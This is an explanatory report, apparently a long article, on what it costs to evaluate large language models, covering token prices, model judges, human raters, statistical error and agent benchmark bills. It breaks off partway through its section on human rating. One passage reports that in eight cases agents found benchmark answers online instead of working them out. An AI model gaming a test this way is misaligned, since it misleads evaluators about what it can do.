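# The cost of evaluating large language models: human raters, automatic scoring and small test sets

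## What an evaluation consists of and where its costs arise

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes answers to the text users give it. People evaluate a model by giving it a fixed set of tasks and scoring its answers. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a new version is better than the last, companies use them to choose between models on sale, and government bodies use them to find out what a new model can do. A benchmark is a published set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and many benchmarks contain thousands of tasks. Each task costs money both when the model writes its answer and when a person or program scores it.

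### One prompt from start to finish

A test item is a single prompt, such as a request to explain to a tenant how to recover a deposit from a landlord who does not reply. The model writes an output, perhaps 300 words of advice, and a scorer rates it, which may mean marking it pass or fail or giving it a mark from 1 to 5. The evaluator repeats this for every item in the test set and averages the ratings. If the ratings are pass or fail, the average is a pass rate. To compare a second model with the first, the evaluator gives it the same items, has the same scorer rate its outputs, and compares the two averages. If one model passes 71% of the items and the other 68%, the evaluator still has to judge whether the three-point difference would persist on a new set of items.

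Developers charge for the writing step by the token, the unit into which a model divides text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word, so 300 words of advice come to about 400 tokens. Input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the answer) have separate prices, and output tokens usually cost several times as much. Many current models also produce reasoning tokens, working notes that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills these as output. The price of one output is therefore

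input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If the deposit prompt is 100 tokens long and the model spends 1,600 tokens on reasoning before its 400-token answer, the output costs about eight cents. Without the reasoning, it would cost less than two. OpenAI warns that a model with a lower price per token can produce a higher bill, because models split the same text into tokens differently and reason at different lengths.

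### What can score an output

The cheapest scorer is a short program that compares the output with a stored answer. Exact matching suits multiple-choice questions, numbers and names. If the output is code, the program can run it. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports about Python software, a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. A program can also score an agent run, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools to complete a task, if the task has an end state that the program can check. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the scorer should check whether the reservation is in the database, regardless of what the agent tells the customer at the end.

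Exact matching fails on free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which state the same fact but do not match as strings. Advice to a tenant has far more acceptable wordings, and no stored answer covers them all.

One alternative is a model judge, a second language model that scores the output using a rubric, the written criteria for scoring. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), a study of essay marking, each judge received the official rubric and a student essay and had to return a whole number from 1 to 6 with a one-sentence reason. The token formula also gives the cost of such a rating. The study estimated token use for 1,000 essays from the average for the first 100. Input tokens hardly differed between judges because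 all of them read the same rubric and essays, so the differences in cost came from output tokens, including reasoning, and from list prices.

The other alternative is a human rater, who may be a crowd worker, a trained assessor or a subject specialist. Evaluators usually check a model judge against human ratings, though Commey notes that these also vary with the rubric and the rater's expertise. According to Commey's rough figures, drawn from earlier studies, exact matching costs about a cent per 1,000 and takes seconds, a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours, and human rating costs $1,000 or more and takes days.

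Because of these gaps, evaluators are tempted to rewrite open tasks as closed ones. As a multiple-choice item, the deposit question would test whether a model can recognise good advice, not whether it can write the advice a tenant needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators, warns of this temptation to test whatever a machine can easily score. It asks evaluators to treat automation as a design decision in its own right.

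### The cost equation

All of these costs fit into one equation:

**total = setup + models × items × repeats × (price of one output + ratings per output × price of one rating)**

"Repeats" is the number of times each model answers each item. Evaluators repeat items because a model's answers vary between attempts. The price of one human rating is the rater's hourly cost multiplied by the time the rating takes.

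*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic translation prices for the last term. It estimates that one professional linguist's pass over 10,000 translated segments costs $48,920, or $4.89 a rating. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does the same work for about $85, less than a cent a rating. At the eight cents per output used above, evaluating two models on 1,000 items, with one repeat and one rating per output, costs about $9,940 before setup if the linguist does the rating, and ratings make up 98% of that. With the judge, the total is about $177, and outputs make up 90%. Cheaper outputs would therefore cut the bill substantially with the judge but hardly at all with the linguist.

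Collecting an agent's outputs can cost more than scoring them, because a single output may consume millions of tokens. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, budgets $1,812 for collecting outputs and $1,131 for scoring them, including writing the rubrics. A more expensive judge can make scoring the larger cost. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 research papers, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) prices the agent runs at about $8,000 with OpenAI's older o1 model. Scoring costs $1,320 with a small judge, but with o1 as the judge it would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total.

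Modest evaluation designs become expensive because the numbers of items, repeats, runs, models and raters multiply. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, sends only part of its test set to human raters: 45 items of one type, 25 of another and 30 of a third. Three repeats in each of two separate runs turn these 100 items into 600 outputs per model. Twelve models produce 7,200 outputs, and two raters for each output make 14,400 ratings. At 25 ratings an hour, the work takes about 576 hours. The protocol's rule is to fix the rating budget first and cut the test to fit, and it lists the possible cuts in advance. Dropping one repeat for the first type of item reduces the total to about 490 hours. Using a smaller sample of the third type then reduces it to 432, and testing ten models instead of twelve reduces it to 360.

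Repeating an evaluation also multiplies the cost of generating the outputs. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running the full set eight times would cost $320,000.

The multiplication leaves out setup costs, which are easy to forget. Setup begins with preparing the items. Anthropic advises that two specialists should independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes, and that each item should have a known solution which the scorer accepts. Someone must then write the rubric and try it on early outputs. Human rating adds recruitment, screening, training and quality control, and Popov and colleagues point out that an evaluator of translations must repeat much of this for every pair of languages. A model judge needs no recruitment,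 but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check its ratings against human ones on a representative sample, so automatic scoring still requires some human hours. The network also recommends a small trial run, which can reveal a faulty prompt before the evaluator pays for thousands of outputs. Reusing the test set for many models spreads the setup cost over all of them.

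### Money and elapsed time

A design can be affordable and still too slow. Popov and colleagues estimate that the linguist's pass over 10,000 segments takes about 3,542 hours, which is about ten weeks' work for ten people at 35 hours a week. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) describes a weekly batch of 100 recorded conversations between people and voice assistants. A rater needs six to eight minutes for each recording, so three raters per recording take about 35 hours a week in total, while two model judges cost a few dollars. The study emphasizes throughput more than the saving. Rater hours limit how many recordings a team can check, and with model judges doing most of the rating, the team could feasibly check 1,000 a week. These are internal estimates, but any team that must decide on a release within days faces the same constraint.

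The price of generating outputs also depends on how quickly the evaluator needs them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing, for work that can wait, at half the standard rate and a fast mode at double. Evaluations rarely need answers within seconds, so most evaluators can use the cheaper batch rate.

### Random error and bias

A model's pass rate on a small test set can be far from its true pass rate by chance. Suppose a model would pass half of all possible items. On ten items drawn at random, its passes would vary like heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, and about a third of such tests would show a pass rate of 30% or lower, or 70% or higher. With 1,000 items, the pass rate would fall between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100.

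The standard error puts a number on this scatter. It is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent items it is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points for 10 items, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, *n*, so halving it takes four times as many items and, excluding setup, four times the money. For marks from 1 to 5, the standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √*n*. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report the standard error beside every score and to treat 1.96 standard errors on either side as the 95% confidence interval.

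The formula assumes that the items are a sample from a larger population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this case from one in which the evaluator only wants to know how a model performs on the fixed questions of one benchmark. In the second case, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, so the simple formula overstates the error. Most people who use a benchmark to choose a model want to know how it would perform on the larger population of questions.

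Repeating questions is a poor substitute for adding new ones when the aim is to measure how a model performs beyond the test set. Repeats average out the model's inconsistency on each question, but they cannot correct for an unlucky choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model always fails to questions it always passes. A second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and further answers can never bring the total reduction above two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts the variance by half and, if the new questions already exist, costs about the same as getting a second answer to each original question.

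When two models answer different items, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is larger than either model's own standard error. If they answer the same items, the evaluator can subtract the scores item by item, which cancels much of the variation caused by item difficulty. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the variance of the gap is half what it would be with different items, at no extra cost.

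Adding test items reduces chance error, because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it doesn't reduce bias, which is error in a consistent direction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that fails 10% of correct outputs and passes 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true pass rate is θ, the judge will on average report 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model with a true pass rate of 50% would therefore average 60%, and one with a true pass rate of 90% would average 84%. With a million items, the first model would still score about 60%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve for θ, but learning them requires human ratings of some of the same outputs.

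Some biases do little harm to a comparison. With these error rates, and the same judge accuracy for both models, a true gap of ten points shrinks to six and the better model stays ahead. Schultzberg (2026) shows in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that the danger is a judge whose accuracy differs between the systems, because the gap can then change sign. Suppose that model A's true score is 70% and model B's is 65%, but B writes so fluently that the judge passes 50% of its incorrect outputs instead of 30%. A then scores 72% and B scores 76%. A larger test set would not correct this ranking, but would make it look more certain.

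Repeating a model judge's ratings does not remove its bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 model judges. Two judges in commercial use had reliability above 0.95 when they repeated a rating, but showed severe position bias, a tendency to favour an output for its place in the pair. Scoring programs that do not use a language model can be biased too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of replicating published research, partly because the scorer rejected "96.12" where the stored answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic corrected the scoring and task faults and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools, it scored 95%.

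### Three ways to lower the bill

Once an evaluator has chosen the models to compare, they can cut costs with cheaper outputs, cheaper ratings or fewer items. Batch discounts lower the price of outputs without changing the result. Lowering a model's reasoning effort also saves tokens, but the evaluation then measures the model at that lower setting, which its users may not choose.

Making ratings cheaper usually means replacing human raters with a program. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically scored questions over a few scored by hand, even if each automatic score is slightly less informative. This is sound advice if the scorer's mistakes are random, because extra items average them out, but not if the scorer consistently favours one of the models. An evaluator can find out which case applies only by comparing the automatic scores with human ratings.

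Using fewer test items reduces the cost of both generating outputs and rating them. If the items are a random subset, the loss of precision can be calculated in advance. Cutting 1,000 items to 250, for example, removes three quarters of the cost beyond setup and doubles the standard error.

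## The cost of generating outputs for a full test set

An evaluator should estimate the cost of running the full test set before deciding whether to shrink it. The evaluator knows the number of items and can look up the prices, but predicting how much text the model will write is hard.

### Estimating the bill

Most evaluators use a model through an API, a paid service that lets their program send prompts to the provider's computers. The bill for one model is the average price per output multiplied by the number of test items and the number of times each item is run.

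The prompts already exist, so the evaluator can count the input tokens exactly, but estimating the output tokens takes a trial run on perhaps 50 items. These should be a random sample, because many benchmarks group their items by subject or difficulty and the first 50 may be unusually easy. Even a random sample gives only a rough figure, since a few very long outputs can make up much of the total. If the standard deviation of the output lengths is as large as their average, an estimate from 50 items has a standard error of 14% (1/√50), and a cautious evaluator would budget for a bill almost 30% above the estimate.

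For example, a model might answer each of 5,000 benchmark items once, with prompts of 500 tokens. In one version of the test it gives short answers of 200 tokens, and in the other it reasons at length and produces 10,000 output tokens per item. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models and tracks what they cost, gives prices for two current OpenAI models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10.

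| Model | Input | Output, short answers | Total, short answers | Output, long reasoning | Total, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $20 | $40 | $60 | $2,000 | $2,020 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $5 | $10 | $15 | $500 | $505 |

Long reasoning costs 34 times as much as short answers for either model. Input makes up a third of the cost with short answers but only 1% with long reasoning, so if an estimate of output length for long reasoning is wrong, the cost estimate will be off by nearly the same percentage.

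Agents reverse this pattern, because most of them send the whole history back to the model at every turn. If the opening prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens of model text and tool results, the input over *T* turns comes to

*T* × *P* + *d* × *T*(*T* − 1) / 2.

A 50-turn run that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per turn uses 2.7 million input tokens, although the finished history is only about 105,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input, to 10.4 million tokens. If the model writes 600 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn, the 50-turn run on GPT-6.2 Astra costs $21.60 for input and $1.20 for output at standard rates. Few evaluators need to pay that much, because providers give large discounts on text that a model has already read.

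Evaluators who run a downloadable model on their own or rented machines pay for GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run:

GPU-hours = GPUs × total tokens / (tokens per second × 3,600).

If a trial shows that eight GPUs together generate 5,000 tokens a second, the 50 million output tokens of the long version take 2.8 hours, or 22 GPU-hours. That costs about $56 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses for Nvidia's H100 processor. The cost is this low only if the GPUs process many prompts at once, because they cost the same per hour when they handle one prompt at a time or when an agent is waiting for a web page to load.

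Some tests need GPUs even if the model runs behind an API. In MLE-Bench, an agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and has 24 hours on one GPU for each, for a total of 1,800 GPU-hours. The same article prices those hours at $2,700 and a single pass with OpenAI's o1-preview at roughly $5,500, including the tokens.

Elapsed time depends on how many prompts the evaluator can send at once. At 62 tokens a second, the speed listed in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, an output of 10,000 tokens takes two minutes and 41 seconds. Five thousand of these, one after another, take more than nine days. Sending 50 at a time cuts this to about four and a half hours, if the provider's rate limits allow it. These limits cap the tokens or requests an account can use in a minute. Under a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, the 50 million tokens would take at least 8.3 hours, however many prompts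 the evaluator sent in parallel. The evaluator therefore needs to calculate both times and plan for the longer one.

### HELM and the cost of testing during training

Testing costs were significant well before agents existed. In 2022 Stanford University released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of 42 test scenarios, and published the cost of testing each model. API fees ranged from $85 for code-cushman-001, an OpenAI model for writing code, to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, a large model from AI21. Models that Stanford ran on GPUs took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours each. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that fees and computing for all 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in total.

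Model developers pay such bills repeatedly because they also test checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training. EleutherAI, a research group, released 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family so that others could study how abilities develop. Running a benchmark on all of them would mean paying for it 2,464 times. Perlitz and colleagues, whose 2024 work the same article cites, warned that testing checkpoints can cost more than pretraining, the main stage of training. This is more likely with small models, which are cheap to train. A developer can avoid most of the cost by testing fewer checkpoints and saving the full test set for the final model.

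### What agent runs cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of what it costs to run agents on test sets. Its 21,730 agent runs in coding, web navigation, science and customer service cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 a run. They used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 each.

That average is a poor guide to the price of any particular test. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average across models, compared with more than $450 for Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of about $46,000 for 242 benchmark runs, a mean of $190. Yet the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks was about $800, or $100 per benchmark, so a minority of expensive runs must account for much of the total. The $46,000 comes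 from the leaderboard's own records after more runs were added, although *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls it an independent reproduction. It is close to the earlier total because the two largely count the same spending.

Costs vary even more within a single benchmark. The article collected the ranges below from the leaderboard in April 2026. The highest cost is also given per task.

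| Benchmark | One pass covers | Cheapest pass | Most expensive pass | Most expensive, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 tasks | $0.19 | $77 | $0.75 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 papers | $2 | $510 | $11 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4 | $1,600 | $32 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web tasks | $5 | $1,610 | $5 |

Token prices explain part of the range. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens when Kapoor and colleagues tested it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Much of the rest comes from the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a model into an agent. A scaffold that sends a full screenshot at every step uses far more tokens than one that sends a short description of the page. In a separate $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project, the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical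 tasks.

Agents that cost more to run were often no more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and completed 42%. With 300 tasks, each score has a standard error of nearly three points, so the two-point gap doesn't show which agent is better, but the first cost about nine times as much. On GAIA, a set of research questions, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. Kapoor and colleagues plotted accuracy against cost on all nine benchmarks and found that the most expensive run was among the best for its price on only one.

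Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their leaderboard's Online Mind2Web evaluations because they expected them to cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined. They also paid to run a customer-service benchmark, then had to discard the scores because they found that its official scaffold contained examples from the test. They might have caught the fault by reading the logs of a few trial runs before paying for the rest.

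All of these figures are for running each combination once. The estimate of $320,000 for eight repeats is the original bill multiplied by eight. By April 2026 the leaderboard had paused new models to focus on reliability. Open-ended investigations can cost more than any benchmark run described here. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reported in October 2026 that it had used about $400,000 in API credits over six days of investigation.

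### What it costs to test current models

The leaderboard's published accounts mostly cover models from 2025. For newer models, the most regular source is the Intelligence Index, a combined score that Artificial Analysis calculates from nine tests. The current version has 5,156 items, but each model must produce 6,252 outputs because some tests repeat each item three or five times.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, generated 54.3 million output tokens for the index at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That is about 8,700 tokens per output, close to the long version of the worked example. At $50 per million tokens, the output cost about $2,715. Claude Fable 5.1 generated 110 million tokens at the same price, for a cost of $5,500. Neither figure includes input tokens.

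Artificial Analysis' headline costs are $6.24 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $10.85 for Claude Fable 5.1. These are weighted averages, so multiplying them by the number of tasks does not give the total bill. They also change with the contents of the index. In September, the company's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave $3.26 per task for GPT-6 Astra under an earlier version of the index, at the same effort and token prices. A cost comparison between two models should therefore use figures from the same version.

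A small number of long tasks can cost as much as thousands of short ones. AA-Briefcase, the index's test of office work, has 91 tasks, each with a large collection of files. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a cost of $17.79 per task for that model, or about $1,600 for all 91. Questions with one short answer can now be expensive too, because models reason at length before giving it. Artificial Analysis (2026) spent about $2,200 running Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

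The full cost of running the index on the strongest models rose quickly earlier in 2026. In February it was $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $2,304 for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GLM-5, a downloadable model, came within three points of Opus 4.6 for $547, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. By June, the cost was $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder. The difference between those two totals is entirely due to token prices, which were exactly twice as high for Fable 5. Both totals may be higher than a careful evaluator would have had to pay, because Artificial Analysis didn't begin reporting the effect of discounts on repeated input until later that month.

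### Falling prices and longer outputs

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. In 2024, *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* listed GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol, a far stronger model, costs $2 and $10.

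The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen faster than the price of a token, because small models keep catching up with older large ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found that this price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only about threefold on another. The trend continued in 2026, when GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index within eleven weeks of Astra's release, at about 15% of the cost per task.

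These savings mainly help evaluators who test an ability that models already had a year ago. But most evaluators want to test the newest models, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. One reason is that models write more. Claude Opus 4.6 used about 58 million output tokens on the index, twice as many as the version before it. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6, and Artificial Analysis (2026) counted roughly three times as many turns in its tests of office work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, although Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored input by 75%.

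Developers have also raised prices on some new models. GPT-6 Astra launched at two and a half times the token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It used fewer tokens, but at the highest effort it still cost about 60% more per task. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* notes that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from a line that Google sells as fast and economical, cost more to run on the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro. A top score does not always require long outputs. In September, GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. Evaluators need a trial run of each new model because they cannot safely predict its bill from its price list or from the previous version's bill.

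### When the score depends on the budget

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that scores now depend on the inference budget, the amount of computation a model may use while answering, and that a model's ceiling may be too expensive to measure. Results for models with adjustable effort support his first claim. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 38 on the Intelligence Index at low effort, then 43, 47 and 50 at the next three settings. The low setting costs $4.47 per task, and the setting that scores 50 costs $10.85. That 12-point difference is larger than the gap between many competing models.

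The index offers weaker support for the claim about ceilings. Fable 5.1 scores 49 at its highest setting, which suggests that extra effort has stopped helping, but the one-point difference could be chance. The tests also limit agents to 500 turns for each AA-Briefcase task and 50 for each task in AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business software, so a flat curve cannot show what the model would do with ten times as many turns. Britain's AI Security Institute has extended its agent tests to millions of steps to study the effect of longer runs, which few other evaluators could afford.

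Kapoor and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. They compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them higher effort did not improve accuracy. They write in their abstract that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. The "high" setting was also modest by present standards, at 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. The comparison is good evidence that more reasoning doesn't always help, but weak evidence about budgets of 50,000 tokens or more.

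A score for a current model is hard to interpret without the effort setting, the limits on tokens and turns, and the cost per item. Two evaluators can report different scores for the same model because one paid for more reasoning. If the highest effort setting is too expensive for the full test set, running it on a random sample of items will at least show whether the score is still rising with effort.

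### Savings that leave the test unchanged

Batch processing is the simplest way to save money. At half the standard rate, it would cut the cost of the long-reasoning version of the worked example on GPT-6.2 Astra from $2,020 to $1,010. Batch processing suits items that need a single reply. An agent needs the result of each step before it can take the next, so a run of 50 turns would need 50 successive batches.

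For agents, caching saves more. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. The model still writes a new output each time, so caching does not change the test. Cached input for GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.40 per million tokens, 95% below the normal rate. In the 50-turn run described earlier, only 103,000 of the 2.7 million input tokens are new. Even if new input carries the 25% surcharge that OpenAI applied to stored text with GPT-6 Astra, the input cost falls from $21.60 to $2.07 and the total from $22.80 to $3.27.

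Caching helps with single replies when items share long instructions or when the evaluator runs each item more than once. GDP.pdf, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents, and each model attempts every task five times. With caching, an evaluator can pay the full price for reading each document on the first attempt and a reduced price on the other four. The attempts should run close together because providers store the text for a limited time. Published costs are only a guide to the saving, because Artificial Analysis applies each model's typical rate of cache use and another evaluator's rate may be lower.

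A cap on output tokens limits spending when a model gets stuck and keeps writing, but a cap that is too low also reduces scores. The evaluator still pays for every token up to the cap, and the unfinished output usually scores zero. If a cap cuts off 10% of outputs and half of those would have been correct, the model loses five percentage points. The loss also differs between models. On GDPval-AA, another of Artificial Analysis' tests of office work, GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 60. A cap of 50 turns would not affect most of Astra's runs but would cut off a typical run of Fable's. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the limit on this test from 100 turns to 250 in June to allow longer work. For reasoning models, it allows as many output tokens as the developer permits. Evaluators who cannot afford that should set the cap well above the length of the longest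 useful outputs in the trial run and report how many outputs reached it.

Reusing published outputs costs almost nothing. An evaluator can apply a new scoring method to old outputs, and one testing a new model may need to generate outputs only for that model. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agent runs so that others could reuse them. Most evaluators publish only a final score, so others can't rescore the outputs. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, offers a common format for evaluation results and tools that convert records from widely used testing software. By April 2026 its public collection held results from dozens of contributors. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, which promotes the project, claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every method of shrinking test sets combined, but gives no supporting calculation.

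Old outputs are a fair comparison only if the model, prompts, scaffold and settings match those of the new test. The model's name is not enough to confirm that the model is the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and that intermediaries could serve versions compressed to different degrees under one name. Rerunning a small sample of items and comparing the results with the stored outputs is an inexpensive way to check for such differences.

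Publishing outputs can also spoil a test, because outputs often reveal its questions and answers. In eight cases on one benchmark, agents tested by Kapoor and colleagues found the correct answer online instead of working it out. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 60% of its index on tests with private items or answers. This protects the scores, but other evaluators cannot reuse much of the most expensive work unless the test's owner gives them access.

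## The cost of human rating, and when rating everything is out of reach

An evaluator can look up a model's price per token, but to price human rating they have to estimate how many minutes each rating takes and what the rater costs per hour.

### Building the estimate

With these two estimates, the rating part of the cost equation becomes

outputs × ratings per output × (minutes per rating / 60) × hourly cost.

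The best way to estimate the minutes needed per output is to time a few people from the intended pool as they rate 20 or 30 real outputs. The mean time is a better basis for the budget than the median, which barely reflects the few outputs that take half an hour. The hourly cost is everything the evaluator pays per hour of rating, including any platform fee or payroll tax.

Published evaluations rarely state what they paid raters, but some give enough information to work out a plausible rate. The translation estimate by Popov and colleagues comes to about $14 an hour for a professional linguist. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. The average project had cost $633 and taken 28.9 hours, so the freelancers earned about $22 an hour. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional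 work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) priced expert review at US median wages, or about $47 an hour. They warn that this is probably too low for their own experts, who averaged 14 years of experience.

Recruiting, training and checking raters also take paid time. OpenAI required the professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and it accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. If screening took even half an hour of staff time per applicant, it would take more than five hours for each person accepted.

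The next step is calibration, in which raters score the same outputs, compare their answers and learn where they read the instructions differently. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave raters videos and written guidance, then kept revising the instructions and auditing the results until raters agreed on at least 85% of a random subset. An evaluation's budget has to cover these practice ratings, even though ratings made under abandoned instructions don't belong in the results.

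Some of the other work will be wasted too. Mazeika and colleagues bought about 550 past projects from freelancers at an average of $41 each but kept just over 200 after review, so each one they kept cost more than $100.

These overheads matter most in small studies. Two raters who each score 100 outputs from each of two models, at five minutes per rating, need 33 hours in total. If ten people share the same 400 ratings and each gets four hours of training, the training takes 40 hours, more than the rating itself. A small study should therefore use few raters, as long as they can finish in time.

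### How the rating format changes the minutes

Rating one output takes roughly as long as reading it and making each decision about it. At 240 words a minute, a rater reads 300 words of advice to a tenant in 75 seconds, and a single score might take another 15 seconds. Checking whether the advice is legally correct could take much longer than both.

A single score requires the fewest decisions from raters, but they must all understand the scale the same way. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate outputs from 1 to 9 and tied the upper scores to what a manager would do with the work. A 7 meant that the output met the minimum standard without any edits, and a 9 meant that it was better than an average worker's.

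In a side-by-side comparison, the rater reads two outputs to make one decision. Raters for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to compare an agent's work with a professional's, and 17.4 minutes to compare the work of two agents, with the professional's version as a reference. Comparing two agents directly covers two outputs at once, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs for every item. An evaluator can reduce the work by comparing every model with one fixed reference, as GDPval does with work by professionals, or by comparing each pair on only a sample of the items. The Remote Labor Index compared each pair of agents on a median of 25 of its 240 projects.

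In error marking, the rater finds each mistake, labels its type and judges how serious it is. If each mark takes 40 seconds, marking two errors takes 80 seconds and marking twelve takes eight minutes. Outputs from weak models therefore take longer to rate than outputs from strong ones. The reverse can happen when raters give only an overall verdict. Mazeika and colleagues told raters to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable, so bad work was quick to reject. They expect rating times to rise as agents improve.

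Long rubrics add time even when outputs are short. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians made up to 30 decisions about each response, and each of two groups covered 5,750 responses. At 20 seconds per decision, a full rubric would take ten minutes, and one group would need about 960 hours. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tested business advice for European executives. Experts gave each response five scores, checked it against five to ten requirements and ranked it against the other models' responses. This took about 50 minutes per response, and reading alone would account for about half an hour, since the responses averaged 7,500 words.

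### Rating 12,000 items for ten models

Suppose that a benchmark has 12,000 open-ended items and an evaluator wants three people to rate every output from ten models. At five minutes per rating, the work takes

12,000 × 10 × 3 × 5 / 60 = 30,000 hours.

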